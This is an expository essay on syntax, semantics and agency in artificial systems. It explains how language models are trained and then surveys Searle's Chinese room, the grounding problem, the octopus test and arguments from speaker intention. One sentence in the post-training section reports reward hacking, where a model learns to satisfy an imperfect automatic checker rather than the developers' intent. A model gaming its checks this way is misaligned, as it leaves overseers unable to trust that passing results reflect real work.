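# Syntax and semantics as a test of meaning and agency in artificial systems

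## The question and the concepts it uses

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a computer program can mean anything by the symbols it produces. Sceptics hold that a computer only rearranges symbols according to their form, and that the meaning comes from the people who write and read them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new case in this dispute because they write fluently on almost any subject and learned to do so mainly from text. The dispute is partly about language and what connects words to things, but it is also about agency, since some philosophers think that nothing can mean anything to a system without goals of its own.

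Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she has just made tea, and asks whether her small son can safely touch the kettle. The chatbot replies that the kettle is hot. She takes the sentence to be about the kettle on her counter, and she could check it by touching the kettle. The chatbot has never been near a kettle. What, if anything, makes its sentence about a kettle? Is the sentence about a kettle for the chatbot, or only for her?

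### How a language model produces the sentence

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that together turn an input into an output. The input is text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer in the light of the other tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model has to connect "it" with "class". At the end the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

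P(next token | preceding tokens)

After "The kettle is", the token "hot" has a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

The probabilities start out useless, and training improves them. A training program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text, often trillions of words, and looks at the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

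loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, a model that gives "hot" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that token, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. In this procedure, called next-token prediction, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then continues with more text. Only text enters the formula, which has no term for kettles or heat.

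The result is a base model, which continues texts rather than answering questions. Given the woman's question, it might add three more questions that a worried parent could ask. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares a small base model with an instruction-tuned one on the same instruction, and the base model continues the instruction as if it were an unfinished passage.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. They train it on sample instructions paired with good replies. They also collect people's choices between competing replies, commonly train a second network to predict those choices, and adjust the model so that its replies score higher. In mathematics and programming, a checking program can replace the human judges. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a checker returns +1 or −1 for each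 answer. If the check falls short of what the developers wanted, the model will learn to satisfy the check, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

The fact that a model was trained to predict tokens does not show that it does nothing else, or that it cannot reason or represent anything. Millière and Buckner call inferring this from the model's training the redescription fallacy. Anyone who does so mistakes the original training task for a complete description of what the system does, and ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things. Rejecting the inference still leaves open what else, if anything, the model does.

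Engineers use "agent" to mean a model with tools. Van Duijn and colleagues give the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, runs the tools and feeds the results back. If the kettle has a thermometer on the home network, the model can write a request for the reading, the harness fetches "96 °C", and the model then writes that the kettle is hot. The chatbot without tools received only the woman's report, whereas the agent's sentence depends on the state of the kettle, although the reading still reaches the model as more tokens. An argument that works against a base model may therefore need revision before it works against an agent.

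### Syntax and semantics

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for combining and transforming them, regardless of what they stand for. Semantics is what the symbols stand for and the conditions under which they are true or correct. Block and Rey (1998) point out in *Mind, computational theories of* that arithmetic on paper has both, because the rules of addition apply to numerals and the numerals name numbers. A child adding 7 and 5 can write 2 and carry 1 by attending only to the shapes of the digits. Semantics covers what the digits name and whether it is true that seven and five make twelve.

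In the debate about language models, "syntactic" has at least three uses, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Linguists use "syntax" to mean grammatical form. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but nonsensical, and he thought that no statistical model could tell it from the same words in a jumbled order. Current models have largely overturned that kind of doubt. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that is sensitive to grammar gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the noun just before the verb is singular. According to *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), base models can write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat that barks, but struggle to write ungrammatical ones. Saying that a model has syntax in this grammatical sense therefore credits it with an ability.

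Philosophers of computing use the word "syntax" for formal symbol manipulation. The idea comes from mathematicians such as David Hilbert, who treated a proof as a game with symbols in which every move depends on their form. "Formal" here means non-semantic, as an archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains. A machine can make the moves because they require no grasp of meaning, and if the rules are well chosen, the moves still lead from true premises to true conclusions. John Searle's argument that programs lack semantics relies on this sense of "syntax".

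Language models fit the formal picture awkwardly because they do not apply explicit rules to discrete symbols. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) notes that they encode information on continuous scales and process it by matrix multiplication, among other differences. A sceptic can still make a broader claim, which the entry's later version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the generalized formality thesis. It holds that all computation, including that of neural networks, is insensitive to semantic properties. Most researchers who model the mind with neural networks accept this thesis, so the awkward fit does not by itself defeat the sceptic.

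A more radical complaint is that machines lack even syntax. Kuczynski (2006), in *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*, argues that talk of "form" confuses grammatical structure with physical shape. The mark "or" might mean "banana" in another language, and sentences containing it would then have a different structure or none at all. A process that responds only to shapes would therefore not be responding to syntax. His conclusion depends on treating syntax as an aspect of semantics, which is hard to reconcile with logicians' practice of specifying formal languages by the shapes of their symbols.

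The remaining use of "syntactic" refers to statistics about which tokens occur together and how often. "Kettle", for example, often occurs with "boil", "steam" and "tea". Linguists since Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth have held that a word's distribution predicts its meaning. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) tests the effects of co-occurrence and grammar separately by training small models on altered versions of CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children. One version shuffles the word order, which removes the grammar but keeps the same words together. Another replaces words so that verbs no longer appear with their usual content words. Shuffling lowered scores on a test of verb meaning more than replacement did. At least for verbs and models of this size, co-occurrence alone does not account for what a model learns.

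*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a typical sceptical claim, that the models' operations "remain at the level of syntax and distributional patterns". If this means that the models have mastered grammar, it is true but not a criticism. If it means that no step of the computation depends on what the symbols mean, it may be true of every computer, and of brains as well if thinking is computation. If it means that the models have learned only word statistics, it is an empirical claim about what training produces, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

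### Content, and the possibility of error

The content of a sentence or an internal state is what it represents. Content determines when a belief is true, when a perception is accurate, and when a desire is fulfilled. As the woman reads it, the chatbot's sentence has the content that her kettle is hot, so it is true if and only if her kettle is hot. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality", a technical term with no special connection to intending to do something. A sentence or state can be about something that does not exist. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of "Zeus", a name that purports to stand for someone although there is no one for it to stand for.

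Something has derived meaning when its meaning depends on how people interpret it. A blue line on a map stands for a river because people draw and read maps that way, and a road sign means there is a bend ahead because drivers and highway authorities share a convention. A state has original meaning when its meaning doesn't depend on someone else's interpretation. Beliefs seem to have original meaning, since no one has to interpret a woman's belief that her kettle is hot for it to be about the kettle.

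In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) imagine a system similar to a chatbot, a computer that contains an encyclopedia and answers questions people type in. Naive users might think they were communicating with someone. On this line of thought, however, the system is a tool, and its answers are about things because of how people use it. Unlike the automated encyclopedia, a present-day model composes sentences nobody put into it, and this difference may matter.

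Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument", and they favour denying that even mental representations have original meaning. If they are right, lacking original meaning does not set the chatbot apart from its reader, because the reader lacks it too. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's case fails for thoughts, even if it succeeds for language and street signs.

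Their other example is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state, Q, that "means" a quarter has arrived. Sometimes a metal slug also puts it into Q, and its owners call that a mistake. Suppose the machine is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight and size as the American quarter. Its internal workings stay the same, but entering Q is now a mistake when the coin is an American quarter and correct when it is a quarter-balboa. The machine makes errors only relative to what its users want from it.

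Content is a standard of correctness, so a state that could never be wrong would have no content. On a simple causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. A frog has a neural state that is set off by flies and occasionally by bees. On this theory, the state correctly represents a fly-or-bee rather than misrepresenting the bee as a fly, and it will be correct about anything else that triggers it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The usual remedy is to appeal to the state's function, meaning what it is supposed to respond to. Theories of content differ over where that function comes from; in the drinks machine, it comes from the owners.

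A related difficulty is that, even in ordinary thought, many causes of an idea are not what the idea is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the case of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought and no dog was present, yet the person has made no mistake. Words are likewise the immediate cause of almost everything a chatbot writes. A theory that explains why the person's thought is about dogs and not about questions would therefore partly explain what it would take for a model's state to be about kettles.

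### Four questions that often pass for one

People who ask whether a chatbot "really understands" may be asking whether its outputs mean anything, whether its internal states represent the world, whether the system understands, or whether it acts on goals of its own. In their survey *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner observe that critics often conflate distinct objections under the broad charge that models lack understanding.

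The questions can have different answers. A railway timetable has meaning, although the press that printed it does not represent anything. A clerk can copy a warning in Hungarian without understanding it. A frog's brain may represent flies even though the frog will never produce a sentence, and a bacterium that swims towards sugar arguably has a goal without understanding anything.

Even the question of whether outputs have meaning is two questions. "The kettle is hot" has a standing meaning in English, whoever or whatever produces it. A speaker may also mean something by it on a particular occasion, such as a warning to keep a child away. It is much easier to accept that the chatbot's sentence has the standing meaning than that the chatbot meant it as a warning, since meaning something by a sentence seems to require an intention.

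Some authors deliberately separate the question of semantics from the question of understanding. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, sets aside the general problem of understanding and asks only about the semantics of words and sentences. Others connect the two questions. *Why machines do not understand* (2023), a reply to the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, reports that he starts from the idea that where there is semantics there is also understanding, and argues that machines can understand language because they are capable of semantics. The reply denies that language models have any semantics.

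A further question is whether the system is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be that system. Millière and Buckner point out that a limited form of agency would not entail consciousness. A machine might represent kettles, and even pursue goals, without feeling anything.

### The main positions

Searle argues that running a program can never be enough for meaning, because a program only follows formal rules. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reach a similar conclusion about language models, arguing that no system can learn meaning from the form of text alone. Some philosophers of language disagree, and hold that a model's words get their meaning from people. On this view, a chatbot's word "kettle" refers to kettles because the chatbot learned it from the text of speakers who used it for kettles.

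On the other accounts, meaning comes from something other than words. In teleosemantics, a state is about kettles if evolution, learning or some similar process kept it because it carried information about kettles. Enactivists hold that things have meaning only for a being that must act to keep itself in existence, as a living body must but a chatbot need not. On sensorimotor accounts, concepts such as "hot" get their meaning from perceiving and handling things. Connecting a system to a thermometer on the kettle would then be at least a small step towards meaning, but an enactivist could reply that the temperature still doesn't matter to the system.

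## Searle's argument that programs have syntax but no semantics

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the program answers that he did not. The story leaves this out, but the program has stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, disagreed, and his argument became the best-known case for the view that computers have syntax but no semantics.

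In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gave the name "strong AI" to the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind, and that its program explains how human minds work. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. He tested a theory of mind by imagining himself doing whatever its proponents think is enough for understanding, and asking whether he would then understand.

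### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. They then pass him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He can follow every rule by looking only at the symbols' shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

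After a while the programmers write such good rules, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way, and the people outside find those answers equally good. Yet he knows that the English story is about a man and a hamburger, and has no idea what the Chinese one is about. In answering the Chinese questions, he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either. He thought it had no understanding at all, whereas he understood German poorly.

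The idea of a person carrying out a program by hand predates Searle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote instructions for chess that someone could follow without knowing the game. In a 1961 Russian story, 1,400 students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

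### The argument in numbered steps

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out as three premises, which he called axioms, and a conclusion:

- Axiom 1: Computer programs are formal, that is, syntactic.
- Axiom 2: Human minds have mental contents, that is, semantics.
- Axiom 3: Syntax is by itself neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
- Conclusion 1: So programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

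Programs are formal in that a programmer can let their symbols stand for anything. Syntax would be "constitutive of" semantics if semantics consisted in syntax, and "sufficient for" semantics if it guaranteed semantics. The argument needs the first axiom to mean that programs have no relevant properties besides their syntax, since a program might otherwise get its semantics from one of those properties. In a 1984 version of the argument, Searle did write that programs are "purely formal".

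Searle concluded only that running a certain program is not enough to make something think, a narrower claim than many readers suppose. He thought that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He also thought that someone might one day build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He allowed that a computer can think, in the trivial sense that one can describe a brain as a computer.

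Searle's argument depends almost entirely on axiom 3, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. He defended it in two ways that are hard to reconcile, writing that the Chinese room had demonstrated it and also that it was a logical truth. Syntax and semantics do differ by definition, but that alone does not establish the axiom, because one property can guarantee another that is defined differently. For example, having equal sides is not the same property as having equal angles, yet any triangle with equal sides also has equal angles.

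Searle had a better argument for the axiom. He imagines getting bored in the room and reading the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The shapes and the rules fit all these readings, so they cannot determine what the symbols mean. The argument is strong for symbols considered in isolation, but weaker once they have regular causes and effects outside the room, because those might favour one reading over the others.

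### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, like the central processor in a computer. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the symbols, and perhaps the whole understands Chinese although the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

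Some defenders of the reply say that a subsystem inside him understands. Searle objected that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the supposed Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He added that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since it can also be described as processing information.

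The memorising answer assumes that if something in Searle's head understood Chinese, Searle would understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several reasons for doubting this. Jack Copeland compares the case to catching a cricket ball, where parts of the brain solve equations that the person could not solve on paper. David Cole imagines the people outside asking questions such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast. One program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, and deny in each that it knew the other. Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than the man running the program, so the man's failure to understand Chinese is not evidence that no one does. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

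Cole's argument doesn't show that such a mind exists. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in one was the fluent output, and whether fluent output is enough was the question in dispute. That objection is fair, but to refute strong AI, as he set out to do, Searle needed to show that running the program creates no understanding anywhere, and the room shows only that it creates none in the person who runs it.

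### The robot reply and the brain simulator

Another reply is that a computer's symbols would have causes and effects in the world if the computer were in a robot with a television camera and working limbs. Searle first noted that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he knows neither fact and has only gained more symbols to match. The chatbot with a thermometer on the kettle likewise only receives more tokens.

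Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the computational theory of mind, agreed with Searle that a program alone is not enough for meaning, but thought he was wrong about the robot reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor held that a man passing slips of paper inside the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that it doesn't follow that every link would fail. Searle also assumes that meaning must be available to someone looking at the symbols from inside. In the 1970s and 1980s many philosophers came to think that what a word refers to depends partly on its causal connections to things, whether or not the speaker can describe them. Sensorimotor accounts of meaning develop the robot reply in this direction.

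Another proposal is a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. Searle imagined replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle thought the simulation copied the pattern of the firings but left out what mattered, the brain's power to produce mental states.

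In the original room, Searle could report that he himself didn't understand. In the water-pipe version, the man only operates the valves, and readers have to judge whether a system of pipes could understand anything. Another case, described in the encyclopedia's article, counts against Searle's conclusion. Surgeons replace Otto's failing neurons one at a time with artificial ones, which Searle controls by radio from his room. Each does exactly what the old neuron did, so Otto's behaviour never changes. If he stops understanding at some point, it is hard to say when, or why it happens at that neuron rather than the next.

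### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who study the mind through neuroscience, agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they denied that this showed much. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), they objected that axiom 3 already carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion, and so begs the question against researchers who think the right arrangement of symbols might produce meaning.

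They built a parallel argument about light to show how little the intuition proves. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An opponent could have argued that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. The opponent would conclude that electricity and magnetism neither constitute nor suffice for light. As proof, the opponent could have had a man wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

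Maxwell was still right. The waving magnet produces waves of the same kind as light, but it moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for the eye to respond to them. The opponent's third premise seemed obvious but was false, and looking into the dark room could not have revealed the mistake. The Churchlands thought the question about symbols likewise needed research rather than intuition. They still expected the programs of their day to fail, and hoped that networks modelled on the brain would succeed.

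Searle rejected the comparison. He argued that electromagnetism explains light because waves have physical effects, whereas 0s and 1s as such have none, except that they bring about the next step of the program. Future physics could not discover anything surprising about 0s and 1s, because there is nothing physical about them to discover. If he is right, the analogy fails, but his case then rests on axiom 1 rather than on the Chinese room.

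### Is a running program purely formal?

Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program on a shelf cannot even add. A running program, however, is a physical process in which voltages cause other voltages and, eventually, words on a screen. David Chalmers illustrated the difference with a parody, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The reasoning fails because baking is a physical process, and its product can have properties that the recipe lacks. Critics think Searle's argument similarly overlooks the difference between a program and a computer running it.

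Searle acknowledged that computers have physical effects, such as the heat and humming noise his own produced. But he argued that if a computer also produced consciousness, the hardware would be the cause, whereas supporters of strong AI hold that the hardware is irrelevant. A program does not depend on any particular material, and could in principle run even on old beer cans powered by windmills.

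A supporter of strong AI can accept that a machine made of beer cans could run the program and still reject Searle's conclusion. Whatever the machine is made of, it runs the program only if its states cause one another in a certain pattern, and that pattern is a physical fact about the machine. The two sides disagree about whether the right causal pattern is enough for meaning, and calling the program formal does not settle this. Searle's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that an abstract program has meaning than against the claim that a machine running it does.

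### Who decides what counts as syntax?

About ten years after the Chinese room, Searle decided that he had granted computers too much. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". A heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it, but something is a computer only if someone treats its physical states as symbols. The 0s and 1s in a computer are voltages that engineers interpret by convention, for example by letting 4 volts count as 1 and 7 volts as 0. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas computer scientists say that trained pigeons could make up a computer, since all that matters is that someone can assign the symbols. Searle claimed that, by the usual definition, even the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some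 pattern in its molecules' movements matched the structure of the program.

The wall example is the weakest part of Searle's case. If someone had pressed a different key, a computer running WordStar would have gone into a different state, but the wall would not have. Searle expected that a stricter definition of computation, requiring causal relations among the program's states, could exclude the wall. He thought his deeper point would survive, because someone must still assign a computational role to each state. But once the causal pattern is fixed, it isn't clear how much an observer has left to decide beyond the labels.

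Searle called this a separate argument from the Chinese room, which he thought had shown that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax. In the Chinese room argument he had assumed that computers have syntax, and he now thought that was a mistake. The two claims are consistent if the first means that syntax would not give a machine semantics even if the machine had a syntax of its own, which the second claim denies.

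The later argument nevertheless undermines a common use of the earlier one, which is to conclude that a computer understands nothing because all it does is manipulate syntax. If syntax is only an observer's description, it cannot be all that the computer does. The same holds for a brain, which Searle agreed can also be described as running programs. Apart from any observer's description, the machine has physical states with causal powers, and neither argument shows whether those powers are the ones that understanding requires.

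### What Searle thought was missing

Searle thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain. He added a fourth axiom to those of 1990, that brains cause minds. He inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, and that no artefact could get them just by running a program. He compared this to saying that an electric car as fast as a petrol car needs an equally powerful engine, which leaves open how to build the engine. One of his examples was thirst. A peptide called angiotensin II causes at least some kinds of thirst by making neurons fire in the hypothalamus. He thought a computer could simulate this down to the last synapse without being thirsty, just as a simulated stomach will not digest a pizza.

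The term "causal powers" explains little until someone specifies which powers matter, and Searle admitted that science was largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that the relevant powers lie in the pattern of connections between neurons, which carries out the right information processing. On that view, a computer could have them too. Searle's example of thirst also favors his argument, because thirst serves to regulate the body's water, while understanding a sentence less obviously depends on any particular chemical.

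In later work Searle extended his conclusion from intentionality to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument does not directly support this shift. But linking understanding to consciousness helps explain why he trusted his own report from inside the room, since if understanding has to be conscious, a man should be able to tell whether he has it. On this view, however, creatures that spoke and acted exactly like people but had no experience would understand nothing, even though nobody could distinguish them from people who do understand and natural selection could not favor one over the other.

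The biggest problem for Searle's method is that inspecting a brain in the same way wouldn't reveal understanding either. Each neuron in the brain of the woman with the kettle takes in chemicals from its neighbours and either fires or doesn't. None of them knows what a kettle is, and an observer who examined them one at a time would never find her understanding. Cole imagines that his own neurons are conscious, and supposes they would find it absurd that together they could understand English.

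Searle answered a version of this objection with the "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and do the work of the nodes in a neural network. The Churchlands had suggested that a big enough gym might understand Chinese even though none of the men did, just as a brain has abilities that no single neuron has. Searle granted the possibility, so he wasn't arguing that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack. But he said any such understanding would have nothing to do with computation, because one man with a rule book could carry out the same computation in sequence. He took it as known that brains produce minds and as settled that computation alone does not. The example of neurons doesn't refute either assumption, but it does show that finding no understanding in a system's parts is poor evidence that the system has none.

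### The argument today

The Chinese gym matters for language models because they are neural networks. A person who knew no English could calculate by hand the probability of each token after "The kettle is", given the weights on paper and an enormous amount of time. If the original argument works against Schank's program, it also works against a language model. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) credits Searle with the standard division between syntax and semantics, and notes that this kind of criticism is older than current systems. Its age is no objection, since Searle meant it to cover any program. Van Duijn and colleagues present the Chinese room as the classic sceptical argument, though they find it tendentious to use a language with over a billion speakers as the example of something unintelligible. They add that Stevan Harnad turned the argument into the symbol grounding problem, the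 question of how symbols defined only by other symbols could be about anything.

Some philosophers now rely more on the later argument about observers. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argues that the physical facts alone do not determine what counts as a state of a computer, where the system ends or how to interpret it. He concludes that consciousness depends on the physical organisation of a system with a metabolism and not on abstract computation, but he leaves open whether artificial consciousness is possible. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because a description can depend on an observer's choices even if the thing described has other properties that do not.

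*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) responds to Searle's point that a simulation is not the real thing. A simulated tikka masala is not a tikka masala, but digitised currency is real currency and a simulated calculator really calculates. Whether a simulated mind is a mind depends on whether consciousness is more like the curry or the calculation, so Searle's argument "does not settle the issue". The paper is about consciousness, but the same question applies to meaning, and Searle assumes that meaning is like the curry when he uses stomachs and engines as examples.

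Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that even a conscious chatbot might not mean anything by its words. He imagines someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Krzanowski infers that consciousness and purposeful activity together are not enough for semantic content. A system would also need states that are correct or incorrect for the system itself, and a commitment to getting things right.

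The example of the copier adds less than it seems to, because the man in the Chinese room was also conscious. Both cases show that a conscious person can fail to understand particular signs, which Searle never denied, but neither shows that a conscious being could lack content altogether. The copier presumably believes that one of the signs looks like a bird, and he can be wrong about whether he has drawn its beak correctly. Krzanowski's requirement that a system have states that can be wrong by its own standard does not depend on the hieroglyphs. He allows that a sufficiently complex functional organisation might in principle meet this requirement, but denies that present language models do.

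## The argument applied to systems trained on text

The man in Searle's Chinese room follows rules that programmers wrote. A language model instead learns the rules that take it from "The kettle is" to "hot" by training on text, most of which people wrote to tell one another something. A sceptic about language models therefore has to argue about learning as well as programs, and show that a system trained only on words cannot learn what those words are about.

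### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish it from Searle's question of whether the machine understands. Harnad asked only whether the machine's symbols mean anything apart from people's interpretations. He asked this about programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and he thought the problem had a solution.

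Harnad's example is a learner who knows no language and must learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Each string of characters the learner looks up is defined only by other strings, so the learner never reaches the things the characters refer to, however long the search goes on.

In the programs of Harnad's day, programmers supplied any connection between symbols and what they stood for. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT in 1968, obeyed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. Its symbols for "red" and "block" matched features of that world because Winograd had coded the match. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to the senses instead. Some internal states would copy the shapes that objects project onto a sensor, and others would pick out the features that members of a category share. He expected neural networks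 to be good at producing both.

Language models are neural networks that represent words as vectors, which differ from the symbols in a dictionary. The shape of the word "kettle" is arbitrary, but training moves its vector close to the vectors of words that people use in similar contexts, such as "teapot". The vector's position therefore directly records how people use "kettle" in relation to other words. But a learner who had all the vectors would still have only numbers related to other numbers, and could go from one to another endlessly, as with the symbols in the dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

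### Five notions of grounding

Part of the trouble in this debate is that researchers use "grounding" for different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, as when "Paris" refers to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects the representation of a word to representations of perception and movement. For "football", these might include the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
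- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure that they understand each other, for instance by asking for a remark to be repeated or put differently.
- Epistemic grounding connects expressions to a store of facts. MYCIN, a program of the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, searched a store of medical rules in this way.

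They treat referential grounding as basic because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations only to further representations. Suppose a system links its vector for "kettle" to a stored image of a kettle. Something still has to make the image about kettles. If the image is about kettles because it resembles them, then the resemblance provides the reference, not the link between word and image. The same question arises for facts in a database and for the thoughts of two people in conversation. Relations among words could form indefinitely many coherent networks, and coherence does not determine which of them fits the actual world. Searle made a similar point when he imagined reading the Chinese symbols as chess moves.

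According to Millière and Buckner, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) do not accept that meaning requires reference. They argue that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they have no clear referents, and that such words get their meaning from their place in a web of concepts. The example of "perpetual motion machine" shows that a phrase can be meaningful without referring to anything, but not that a whole language could do without reference, because someone who understands the phrase already knows the words "motion" and "machine", which do apply to things.

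### The octopus test

The best-known version of the grounding objection to language models comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In 2020 they defined meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, and they thought it hopeless for a system trained only on text to reconstruct the intents.

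Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen life on the islands, but it becomes very good at detecting statistical patterns in the signals. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus might go undetected in small talk, but would fail to give a suitable answer when asked about objects it had never perceived, for example if a castaway wanted to know how to build a coconut catapult.

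Contrary to this prediction, the language models of 2023 often replied plausibly to questions of this sort, as Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that year. A defender could say that the octopus has heard only two people, whereas a language model has read trillions of words, including instructions for building catapults and descriptions of coconuts. The octopus might still fail, but the cause would be too little text, and Bender and Koller had argued that text was the wrong kind of thing to learn from, however much there was.

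Their other claim does not depend on what the octopus can do. In the version Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, the castaways may never notice the change, but the octopus has still had no contact with coconuts, so its signals seem to mean something only to the people who read them. Bad answers from the octopus would have been evidence for this view. Without them, the view rests largely on intuition, as the Chinese room did. The octopus plainly does not know what "coconut" means, but its signal might still be about coconuts, just as a warning in Hungarian has a meaning that the clerk copying it does not know.

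### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also appeal to intentions, but their argument does not turn on contact with things. It has two premises:

- An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions and other attitudes, such as beliefs about what words mean.
- Language models do not have these attitudes.

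They conclude that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning at all.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their support for the first premise with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sport, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention decides which meaning her word has, even when her hearers have good reason to choose the other. They find the same pattern with pronouns and with words such as "tall", since a boy can be tall for a five-year-old and short for a human being.

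Ambiguity alone would not make every output meaningless, because an output might contain only unambiguous words. They therefore extend the argument to all marks and sounds, which mean nothing in themselves and could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. Conventions narrow the choice, but they vary. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada. On their view, the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. This intention need not be a conscious thought, and can consist in Sita's concept of the animal leading her to say "bat".

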